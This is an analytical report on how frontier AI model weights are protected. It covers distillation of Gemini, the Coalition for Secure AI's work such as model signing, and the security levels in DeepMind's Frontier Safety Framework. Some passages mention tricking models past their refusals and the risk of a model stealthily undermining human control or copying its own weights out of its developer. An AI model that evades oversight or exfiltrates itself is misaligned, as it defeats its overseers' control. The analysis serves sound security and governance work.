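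By December, Google seems to have become the preferred target. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites unnamed people with direct knowledge who said that Chinese developers were rushing to distil the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. The article also reports that Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). If these sources are right, distillers go wherever the defences are weakest, so one company's crackdown partly moves the problem to another.

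### When a state-backed firm distils a model

Suppose a government funds an AI company and wants it to catch up with Gemini. The company buys thousands of accounts through resellers, collects several million of Gemini's answers to programming and reasoning problems, and trains its own model on them. The new model is much better at programming than the company's previous one. Nobody has accessed Google's weights, and the logs of Google's storage systems contain nothing unusual.

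This case is partly hypothetical. The American agencies alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, which is weaker than saying that it ordered or paid for it. Google found that state hackers had not attacked frontier models, but this doesn't rule the case out, because a state-backed company could easily appear in Google's records as a private one.

Protecting the weights file would not have prevented the company's gain. RAND counted distillation among its 38 routes, but encrypting the file, isolating the network and screening employees do not stop someone who is using the product. Protecting the file also would not prevent misuse of what the company gained. Anthropic argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign laboratories could use them for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. Anthropic has a commercial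 interest in this argument, but it seems right about the safeguards, since the owner of a distilled model decides what that model will refuse.

A company that copies a model through its public interface gets much less than one that steals the weights. It learns only what the model's answers reveal, and it needs its own chips and engineers to make use of them. It can't copy models that Google hasn't released. Google can also close the company's accounts before it finishes, but has no way to take back stolen weights.

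Refusals are probably the most important limit on copying a model through its interface. If Gemini refuses to help design a biological weapon, the distiller has no answer to copy, while someone with the weights can retrain the model to comply. Weight security therefore does more to contain the most dangerous abilities than to contain general skill at programming or reasoning. Refusals don't protect completely, because a distiller may trick the model into answering, or take a student model that already reasons well and train it on dangerous material from elsewhere.

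Defences at the interface may stop direct distillation fairly easily, but Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a company can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. The developer then sees only ordinary customers. If developers did manage to close both routes, a government that wanted the same abilities would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

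## The Coalition for Secure AI

In July 2024, Google and 13 other organisations founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, to develop AI security practices together. The first example risk in its charter is "stealing the model", which Google had also listed first when it launched SAIF.

### Members and authority

The coalition launched on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a conference in Colorado. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that Google had spent the past year helping to bring the coalition together. They called SAIF "just the first step" and argued that companies need a forum to work out how to put such a framework into practice. OASIS Open, an international consortium for technical standards and open-source software, hosts the coalition.

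OASIS Open (2024) named six founding premier sponsors (Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal) and eight other founding sponsors (Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz). The founders include three of the leading frontier developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta joined in February 2026, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*, and by April the coalition had more than 45 partner organisations.

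According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, each sponsor has one vote on the Project Governing Board, which sets the coalition's strategy and approves its official publications. A Technical Steering Committee advises the board and has one vote on it. David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco chair the board, while J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic chair the committee. Anyone can contribute to the technical work for free, even if their employer is not a sponsor.

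CoSAI's charter (2024) doesn't require members to adopt what the coalition publishes, and it keeps the coalition's work separate from their internal projects. Google could therefore vote to approve a paper without following it. A notice at the end of CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) classifies the paper as a "Non-Standards Track Work Product", so it isn't a formal OASIS standard. The paper comes with no warranty, and OASIS and its members accept no liability for its use. The coalition's papers often use the word "must", but their instructions to organisations are only advice.

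### Scope and workstreams

The charter covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely. Its examples of risks include model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and several ways of extracting private information from a model. It excludes misinformation, hallucinations, bias, hateful content, and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. Because some of the abilities that would make a stolen model dangerous are out of scope, the charter gives little basis for protecting a dangerous model more strongly than a harmless one. It also doesn't define "stealing the model" or name any kind of attacker.

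The coalition began with three workstreams and added a fourth in June 2025. The first covers the software supply chain. It aims to extend SLSA, the anti-tampering framework that Google helped develop, to AI models, so that a consumer can find out who trained a model, how they trained it and whether anyone has changed it since. It published a survey of supply chain risks in June 2025 and the paper on signing in September. As of mid-2026, it had not yet published its planned "maturity model", a scale for judging how well an organisation protects its models from alteration.

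The second workstream, on preparing defenders, has an ambitious charter: to work out what investments would counter the hacking abilities of current and future AI models, and to scale them up as those abilities grow. But its first paper, CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025), is mainly about how businesses should secure the AI they adopt. For example, if a model starts leaking sensitive data in its answers, CoSAI recommends that the security team restrict access to the model, filter the outputs and keep the prompts for investigators, since disconnecting one infected machine won't solve the problem. A framework for responding to AI incidents followed in October 2025.

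The third workstream, on risk governance, maintains the Risk Map and is developing a catalogue of risks and controls, a checklist and a scorecard. In May 2026 the coalition published a framework for dividing responsibility for AI security among the organisations involved. The workstream's proposed outputs also include "responsible scaling policies", which are a developer's commitments to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one example. The list of publications that CoSAI (2026) issued for its second anniversary includes no paper on these policies, though such a paper could have dealt directly with the security of frontier weights.

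Three of the six publications in that list concern AI agents, the subject of the fourth workstream. They cover the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools and data), groups of agents working together, and agents' identities and permissions. The coalition had already published principles for designing secure agents in July 2025. *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* argues that an organisation can't reliably enforce any other control on agents without a trustworthy identity for each one. Such identities could help protect weights where agents work on a developer's own systems, because the developer could then decide which agents may read the weight files.

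### The transfer of the Risk Map

Google donated the Risk Map to the coalition in September 2025. OASIS Open's announcement, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025), is dated 16 September, and CoSAI's *News & Blogs* gives the same date. But an unsigned web page titled *CoSAI* dates the donation to 2024.

The mistake probably dates from October 2024, when Adkins and Venables included an update on the coalition in their post about the risk questionnaire and the map. The coalition then shared the post on its own site. CoSAI's *Google SAIF Risk Assessment* (2024) calls the questionnaire "a new Google tool" and doesn't mention a donation. The July 2024 charter had said only that Google might choose to contribute work from SAIF.

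The donation consisted of data from SAIF, including the map, which the coalition renamed the CoSAI Risk Map and agreed to update and expand. The map now has its own special interest group. Google's version divides organisations into model creators and model consumers, but the coalition's uses seven roles, such as model provider and application developer, to show who is responsible for each control and whom each risk affects. CoSAI publishes the map as tables for people and as data files that security software can read. Santos has also described a four-phase method for putting the map into practice.

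The map still includes model exfiltration. CoSAI's *Metadata Mappings* links it to three entries (model extraction, exfiltration and the theft of intellectual property) in ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, model extraction means copying a model through queries. Google's map treats that as a separate risk from exfiltration, so the mapping blurs the distinction between the two.

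Three months before the donation, CoSAI published *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), which criticizes SAIF. The paper groups SAIF with frameworks from MITRE and Microsoft and argues that they "typically focus on threats to deployed models" and pay too little attention to weaknesses introduced during development. Two of its three editors worked at Google. The criticism gives some support to the description of SAIF as "mainly around application security", though it seems a little harsh on the Risk Map, which already had an entry on tampering with a model's source. CoSAI identified gaps in tracing where models came from, checking that nobody had altered them, and vetting models from untrusted sources, but did not list weight theft as a gap.

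### How model signing works

Signing is the coalition's most developed proposal for protecting model files. For example, if a laboratory signs a model and publishes it through an online repository, a hospital can check that the version it downloads is the one the laboratory made.

1. The laboratory runs each of the model's files through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. For very large files, the laboratory can hash portions separately and do several at once.
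2. It collects the hashes in a list called a manifest. A model may include weights, configuration files and a tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens), and one manifest covers them all.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Others can check the signature without knowing the key, but they can't forge it. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works for any model format.
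4. The hospital decides whether it trusts the signer's identity and checks that the signature is valid.
5. The hospital calculates the hashes of the files it downloaded and compares them with the manifest. If any file it intends to use doesn't match, it should reject the model.

The laboratory can use a long-lived signing key, but someone might steal it and sign malicious models. The open-source project Sigstore offers short-lived certificates that link each signature to an identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify a signature after the certificate expires.

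CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training and verifying the signature just before loading the model. If the laboratory waits until publication to sign, an insider could alter the weights first, and the laboratory would sign the altered version. The signature would still be valid, because it shows that the files haven't changed since they were signed, not that they were safe at that point.

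Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the method to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Google (2025) hopes to extend signing to datasets and eventually to build it into training software, so that developers wouldn't have to change their code.

Signing a model doesn't keep its weights secret. A copy stolen from the laboratory's storage is identical to the original, so its hashes match and the signature verifies. The thief can delete the signature and still run the model, or might keep it to show a buyer that the stolen weights are genuine.

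CoSAI's papers are confusing about whether signing prevents theft. In the supply chain paper, CoSAI wrote that signing would help by "preventing tampering and IP theft". In the later signing paper, it claimed only that signatures let producers assert ownership and detect unauthorised distribution. The example there is a company that tries to pass off its own model as another producer's, which is impersonation rather than theft. Signing might help a laboratory in an ownership dispute after its weights had been stolen, because it could show that it had signed identical files earlier. But a thief could change a few weights, which would give the file a new hash, and then sign it under another name.

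Signing is still worth having against a capable attacker, who may want to sabotage a model instead of stealing it.

### Weight theft, insiders and states in the publications

The supply chain paper is the most natural place for the coalition to discuss stolen weights, because it follows a model from data collection through training and storage to use. The 36 entries in its threat tables include "Model Weight Tampering" but not weight theft. In the text, CoSAI warns that badly configured cloud systems could give outsiders access to model parameters, but it doesn't discuss what would happen if they took a copy.

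The paper gives several examples of insiders tampering with models, but none of insiders stealing them. The insiders alter weights in storage, add a backdoor to the architecture code, or change a checkpoint and force the training run to restart from it. This emphasis affects the advice. For stored training data, CoSAI recommends logging every write operation, which would record someone changing a file but not a thief, who only has to read it. Other recommendations would help against both tampering and theft. CoSAI says that organisations must strictly limit and monitor access to finished models, and that nobody should have more permissions than their job requires.

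The defenders paper refers to insiders as a threat to customer data. Its discussion of model copying deals with the public interface. CoSAI advises security teams to watch for patterns in prompts, response times and usage that may indicate an attempt to extract a model, and suggests that red teams try such extraction themselves. The paper's list of assets a company must protect names proprietary algorithms, intellectual property and training data, but does not mention weights separately.

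Neither CoSAI's supply chain paper nor its signing paper mentions state attackers. The signing paper refers to SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried malicious code to its customers in 2020, but only as an example of attackers getting malicious software signed. The US government attributed that operation to Russian intelligence.

In August 2026 the coalition published the post *Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat*, in which the "insider" is an AI agent. The Risk Map's exfiltration entry, which Google wrote and the coalition inherited, discusses human insiders who steal models. That entry therefore seems to be the coalition's clearest treatment of weight theft.

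### Shared basics and frontier developers

The coalition justifies its approach by arguing that developers face a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines, and that even experienced organisations struggle to assess AI risks without agreed practices. It promises free resources for developers "regardless of their experience or budget". Heather Adkins made a similar point about organisations of all sizes when Google donated the Risk Map.

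I find this fairly convincing for signing in particular.

The method works only if producers and consumers use compatible formats, so no company can make it succeed alone. Frontier developers also benefit from better common practice, because they use many of the same open-source tools as everyone else, and a flaw in one of those tools could give an attacker a way into a frontier laboratory.

The objection is that the guidance suits ordinary adopters of AI and does little for a laboratory targeted by a foreign intelligence service. The defenders paper addresses "enterprises" and discusses questionnaires for vendors. The supply chain paper advises executives to find out where their company uses AI and improve their AI literacy. Security companies that sell to such businesses, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, had become premier sponsors by September 2025, which may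 have reinforced this focus.

Protection against states requires much more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach RAND's highest security level, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The coalition's papers are mostly about software and data. They recommend some hardware measures, such as secure boot (a check that a machine starts only approved software), but don't explain how to vet researchers or guard a building against spies.

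The objection accurately describes what the guidance covers, but it is a weaker criticism of the coalition itself, which set out to help developers of every size. The coalition also publishes its work on GitHub and lets anyone take part, which would make it an awkward place to work out defences against intelligence services. It is still hard to explain why, two years after naming model theft first in its charter, the coalition had listed no publication devoted to it.

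One reason may be that frontier developers discuss weight security elsewhere, in the Frontier Model Forum, a smaller industry body that Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The coalition's charter lists the Forum among the organisations the coalition hopes to work with "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts".

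## The security levels in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) recommends that developers protect a model's weights more strongly the more harm the model could do in the wrong hands. The Coalition for Secure AI, by contrast, gives much the same advice for dangerous and harmless models. Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Google changed the thresholds, the recommended security levels or both in each revision.

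### From a capability to a level of protection

Google built the FSF around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer takes no precautions. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm in a field such as hacking, and then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Google recommends a security level for each CCL.

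Suppose a new Gemini model is becoming good at cyberattacks. Under version 3.1, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Before the first release outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities. The testers add tools and computing power to bring out abilities that a determined user might find.
2. Google compares the results with an "alert threshold", which it sets slightly below the CCL so that it has some warning.
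3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google estimates how close the model is to the CCL and writes a response plan. Most such plans include security for the weights and safeguards on how people use the model.
4. If the model has reached the CCL, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Protecting the weights at the recommended level satisfies the security part of that decision.

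For the misuse thresholds, Google requires safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring only when it releases a model externally, but its condition on weight security also applies to further development. This makes sense because someone can steal a model that Google has never released.

The framework is less reassuring about timing. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" (which combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. If security wasn't ready, Google would pause work or add further checks so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate protection. In version 3.1, Google ties the main assessment to a model's first external release, although it also examines models during development "as appropriate". Google also says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold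 before choosing the specific measures.

If a company waits until a model reaches the threshold before improving security, the weights will have existed for some time, and someone could already have stolen them. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind warned that the security it may need "will take time" to build. A company can tighten permissions quickly, but redesigning its data centres takes longer.

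### Version 1.0: a scale without assignments

Google began with its own scale, from 0 to 4. For every level above 0, it gave a rough equivalent on the scale in RAND's 2023 interim report.

- Level 0, "Status quo", is ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access controls and red-team tests.
- Level 1, "Controlled access" (about RAND's level 3), limits who can reach the raw files of the most valuable models. The company keeps models in development apart from those in production and maintains records of each model's origin that nobody can forge.
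- Level 2, "Lockdown of unilateral access" (about RAND's levels 3 to 4), stops people outside the core research team from reading raw weights on their own, except where they have a business need.
- Level 3, "High-trust developer environments" (about RAND's level 4), makes those who can still read the weights alone do so from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations that keep detailed logs.
- Level 4, "Advanced protection" (about RAND's level 5), generally keeps people away from the weights altogether, even if several of them act together. The company trains and runs its valuable models on dedicated hardware, with chips that support confidential computing.

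This is the most concrete description of weight security in any version of the FSF. An auditor could check, for example, whether researchers used locked-down workstations. But in 2024 Google didn't assign a level to any of the seven CCLs it had defined, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. It left that to "future work", so a reader couldn't tell which models ought to have strong protection.

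### Versions 2.0 and 3.0: RAND's scale

In version 2.0, Google added the missing security level assignments and replaced its own scale with RAND's. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. Google also removed the autonomy threshold, which had covered models able to acquire resources and run copies of themselves. It noted that SL2 would be adequate for misuse of that ability.

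SL2 is lower than level 1 on the old scale, which was the first step up from the status quo and was already close to RAND's level 3. This doesn't show that Google lowered its standards, because it had never promised level 1 for any particular model and had based its equivalents on RAND's interim scale. Google did drop the top of the scale, since the old level 4 was close to RAND's level 5 and no later version recommends SL5 for any CCL.

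In version 3.0, Google kept the levels but changed several thresholds. It added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and recommended level 2 for it. It dropped a threshold for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. It also widened the weapons threshold to cover help for "low to medium resourced" actors instead of only low-resourced ones.

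Google also changed when level 3 applies. The 2024 threshold for accelerating AI research covered a model that "could" speed up a leading laboratory's work if widely deployed there. Version 2.0 changed the wording to "can or has been used". Since version 3.0, the threshold has covered only a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development and has substantially raised the rate of progress. Google also removed its example of such an increase, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate.

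Google can tell from its own experience whether a model meets the new wording, which is probably easier than predicting what the model could do. But on a strict reading, the framework recommends level 3 only after the model has sped up research, and the model is just as useful to a thief before Google has used it. The alert threshold should give some earlier warning.

### Version 3.1: levels 2+, 3 and 4

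Google currently recommends Security Level 2+ for the thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Level 3 for accelerating AI research, and Level 4 for automating it. The weapons threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No level (biological only) | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
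| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | No level | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | No level | 2 | Removed | Removed |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | No level | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Automating AI research | No level | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Autonomy | No level | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Stealth that could undermine human control | Not covered | No level | No level | No level |

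No threshold carries level 5.

Google defines Security Level 2+ as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". It gives these examples:

- teams that deal specifically with insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that systems handle untrusted inputs only in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments where malicious code can do little damage
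- red-team exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, including "advanced persistent threat" groups (skilled hackers, often working for a state, who may stay inside a network for months)
- active searches for intruders, with people ready to respond at any hour.

Level 3 may include the measures at 2+ and others to prevent unilateral access, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights, stronger data centre security, further hardening and fewer points where an attacker could try to get in. Google describes each of these levels in a one-sentence footnote. Level 4 is the only level Google recommends that corresponds to state attackers, but Google doesn't specify in the footnote how to isolate the weights or what better data centre security involves.

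Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds at which a model may cause significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control. Google doesn't recommend a particular security level for either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments against both kinds of threshold.

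Google didn't issue a press release for the version of the framework that introduced 2+. A member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, pointed out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that every other version had one. Google instead added a note about the new TCLs to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues, but the note doesn't mention 2+. The framework's reasons for applying 2+ at the three misuse thresholds are almost word for word those it previously gave for level 2. Google says elsewhere in the document that the extra measures are meant to protect against insiders and non-state actors, but it doesn't explain why these thresholds now call for them.

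### Where Security Level 2+ fits

RAND's SL2 is meant to stop lone professional hackers (OC2), and SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders (OC3). The attackers Google names for 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, are almost exactly RAND's OC3 class. Google's 2+ therefore looks equivalent to SL3 if we compare only the attackers each is meant to stop.

The measures are different, though. Google's examples in versions 3.0 and 3.1 give a rough idea of what each step adds:

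- Level 2 covers authentication, access management, physical security, protection for staff devices, secure storage for models, the repair of vulnerabilities and responses to suspicious activity.
- Level 2+ adds vetting, specialist insider risk teams, sandboxing, checks on training data, tougher red-teaming and round-the-clock monitoring.
- Level 3 adds controls to stop people from accessing sensitive systems alone, along with hardened infrastructure and barriers to moving data out. RAND's own account of SL3 includes "permitted interfaces", which let people use the weights without being able to copy them freely.

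An engineer who is deeply in debt and has permission to read a model's weights might find a buyer for them. At level 2, the company verifies the engineer's identity at login, which doesn't prevent the theft, though the company might notice something suspicious later. At level 2+, a background check might have revealed the debt, and the insider risk team is more likely to spot an unusual download, but the engineer can still start the download alone. At level 3, the company could require a colleague to approve the download, so the engineer would have to deceive or recruit someone else.

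Google is also more cautious about what 2+ achieves than RAND is about SL3. RAND's goal is a system that can likely thwart OC3 attackers, while Google says only that it designed the extra measures to "address risks" from them. Google probably means that 2+ should stop OC1 and OC2 attackers and make theft considerably harder for OC3 attackers, without any assurance that most OC3 attackers will fail.

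State operations (OC4 and OC5) are outside its stated purpose, though some of the measures would still help against them. A background check might expose an applicant sent by an intelligence service, and a red team that imitates state-backed groups will look for weaknesses those groups could use. A company also can't always tell whom an intruder works for. But RAND's class for standard state operations corresponds to level 4, and Google recommends that level for only one capability, automating AI research.

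The step from level 2 to 2+ may be smaller in practice than it looks from the list, at least at Google. In a separate passage about employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities, Google describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls", so at least one of the six examples seems to have been standard there already.

The review of training data doesn't fit on RAND's scale, because RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not tampering. In version 3.1, Google widened the purpose of its security measures to cover "unauthorized modification" of weights as well as exfiltration. Level 2+ is therefore partly a point between SL2 and SL3 and partly a protection against tampering.

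### Goals instead of a checklist

Since version 2.0, Google has adopted only the goals of RAND's levels, not the benchmarks. When it recommends level 3, it means security "generally aligned" with the goal of stopping OC3 attackers, by whatever means it considers suitable.

There is a good argument against a fixed list of security measures. Google expects the measures to change substantially as research on AI security progresses, and a company following a fixed list could spend its time on controls that no longer matter. RAND didn't intend its benchmarks as a compliance standard either.

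However, security is harder for outsiders to assess when a framework sets a goal without benchmarks. RAND wanted companies, governments and others to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. It worried that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could have consequences far beyond the company. A regulator with a benchmark could at least ask whether a particular control was in place. Without one, it has to judge whether the whole system would probably defeat a million-dollar operation, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company.

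Google could test the goal directly by giving a red team the resources of an OC3 attacker and seeing whether the team can reach the weights. It says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, but it doesn't specify a test that a system must pass to count as level 3.

The AI research thresholds raise a further difficulty because Google wants the security there partly to prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company. RAND's classes measure a human operation's staff, time and money. A model that tried to escape would start inside the developer's systems, perhaps with permission to use many of them, so it's unclear which class it would belong to. Google acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for this use, and says it relies on the scale because nothing more useful exists.

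### A minimum for the whole field

Google presents the levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. It also believes the recommendations will work only if all frontier developers follow them, and stresses this most for level 4.

Google DeepMind called protecting model weights a collective-action problem. If four companies have models that can automate AI research and only one of them protects its weights at level 4, a thief who wants that ability can try the other three. The careful company has paid for expensive security, but the world is only slightly safer. The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get its most advanced abilities anywhere else.

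In version 2.0, Google warned that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that warning in version 3.0. The GovAI commentary says version 3.1 "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks". That slightly overstates the commitment, since Google's word is "recommend" and the framework lets the company accept a lower level.

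### When Google may judge other security adequate

The rule that allows this first appeared in version 3.0. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL can meet the security condition in any of these ways:

- Google has protected its weights at the recommended level.
- Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate. Its example is that existing measures match or exceed the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks.
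- Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Version 3.1 is slightly stricter than 3.0. In 3.0, Google introduced the conditions for accepting a risk with "for example", so a model could have passed on grounds that Google hadn't listed. Google has now removed those words, but the second route still gives it wide discretion. The TCL on stealth has no recommended level to compare with, so acceptance depends on Google's judgement about adequacy or open release.

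Suppose a Google model reaches the cyberattack threshold, but its weights have level 2 protection instead of 2+. If two rivals also protect similar models at level 2, Google could judge its own security adequate because it matches theirs.

Whether that is sensible depends on why the other models have less protection. If one of them is an open model that anyone can download, guarding an equally capable model does little to keep the capability from criminals. If the other models are closed but badly protected, a thief still has to steal one and may fail, so guarding the model can still help. Google's example doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

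Google also changed when it may adjust the recommended levels themselves. In version 2.0, it said it might do so if a model was no more capable than "widely available" models that hadn't demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, the comparison has been with publicly available models that have "weaker security applied". The test therefore no longer depends on evidence that such models are fairly safe to have in circulation, only on how well other developers protect them.

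Google also doesn't explain how it would make the comparison, including how many other models it would consider and whether it would look at the best-protected one or the worst. It may have trouble finding out how well other companies' models are protected, since a company has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, identify a more serious problem with comparisons of this kind. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. Google's rule is open to that objection. If each developer may match the others,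 one company's cut in security gives the rest a reason to accept less, and model weights can become easier to steal across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

All the companies in the study scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, so vague commitments are not unique to Google. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and finished before version 3.1 came out. That version keeps the comparison with other models.

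Some discretion is probably necessary, because RAND's levels are broad and a company might have excellent security that doesn't fit neatly into one of them. A rigid rule could also tempt a company to decide that its model hadn't quite reached the threshold, which would be worse than admitting that its security was slightly below the recommended level. But Google could publish its reasons each time it used this discretion, which version 3.1 doesn't require.

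The rule may also have legal consequences. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. If Google protected a model at less than the recommended level, a prosecutor would have to show that Google hadn't really judged the security adequate, or that no such judgement was possible.

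Who makes the judgement therefore matters a great deal. In its single paragraph on governance, Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has procedures for escalating concerns. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls Security Level 2+ especially valuable at a time of growing concern about insiders, but criticises the governance paragraph for leaving out who takes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree. It also objects that Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed", without describing their role or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

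Governments may not hear about a borderline decision either. Google aims to share information with the authorities when a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google has judged the weights adequately protected, it could reasonably conclude that any risk from theft has been mitigated and that it has nothing to report.

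## DeepMind's reasons for not recommending higher security

Google recommends protection against state-level attackers (level 4) only for models that can automate AI research. In version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google gives six reasons for recommending lower levels for other models, most of them in a sentence or two.

| Reason | Premises | Conclusion | Where Google uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
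| Cost | Strong security slows research. For most thresholds, the extra protection isn't worth the delay. | Developers should apply a lower level. | Cyberattacks, manipulation, accelerating AI research |
| Similar models | Other publicly available models have the same abilities. Their developers protect them less. | Protecting one more model adds little. | All thresholds |
| Whole field | A thief can go to the least protected developer. No company controls its rivals' security. | Strong security works only if everyone adopts it. | All thresholds, especially automating AI research |
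| Weak thieves | Actors with low to medium resources would gain most from help with weapons. They are unlikely to be capable thieves. | Developers don't need to go above 2+. | Weapons |
| Adaptation | Defenders can automate their work. Society can adjust after a theft. | A stolen hacking model would do too little harm to justify more security. | Cyberattacks, and in a similar form manipulation |
| Whole systems | Research speeds up when models work inside a larger system. The weights are only part of it. | Stealing the weights matters less, so level 3 is enough. | Accelerating AI research |

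### The cost to research

Google gives "costs to innovation" as a reason not to recommend higher security for models that can be used for hacking. It gives a similar reason for models that can be used for manipulation or to accelerate AI research. It accepts such costs only for a model that can fully automate AI research, and it doesn't estimate them for any capability threshold.

RAND's benchmarks suggest how higher security might hamper a company's work. At SL4, a company bans devices near the weight storage, fits specialised hardware to every external interface and maintains four independent layers of security. At SL5, nobody may use the systems that hold the weights unsupervised, and engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a live product. Researchers who are used to starting an experiment whenever they like would find these rules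 restrictive.

RAND's experts disagreed about how much tighter security would hurt productivity. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters thought this would barely affect legitimate work, while opponents expected severe harm. RAND noted that restrictive interfaces to the weights can considerably reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

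The argument that higher security is too burdensome is much stronger against SL4 than against SL3. RAND wrote that SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. SL3 is also demanding, since it includes approval by several people for sensitive actions and a well-funded outside red team. But Google already recommends level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, so it presumably thinks a developer can work under those conditions. The burden alone doesn't explain why Google recommends only level 2+ for a model that greatly helps hackers.

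The developer is also the one weighing security against research speed. Security slows its own research, while most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. Even a company that weighs the two honestly can therefore choose too little protection.

Google could reply that delay also harms the public, especially if a careful developer falls behind a careless one. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog and is generally critical of the companies, partly agrees. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that assurance of safety would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less safe companies would be rushing ahead. This is a reasonable defence of stopping short of SL5, but not of stopping short of SL3, which Stein-Perlman thought appropriate for the models of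 August 2025.

### Equally capable models with weaker protection

Google says the "marginal benefit of higher security is limited" if other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security. The clearest case is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights without having to steal them. Others can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

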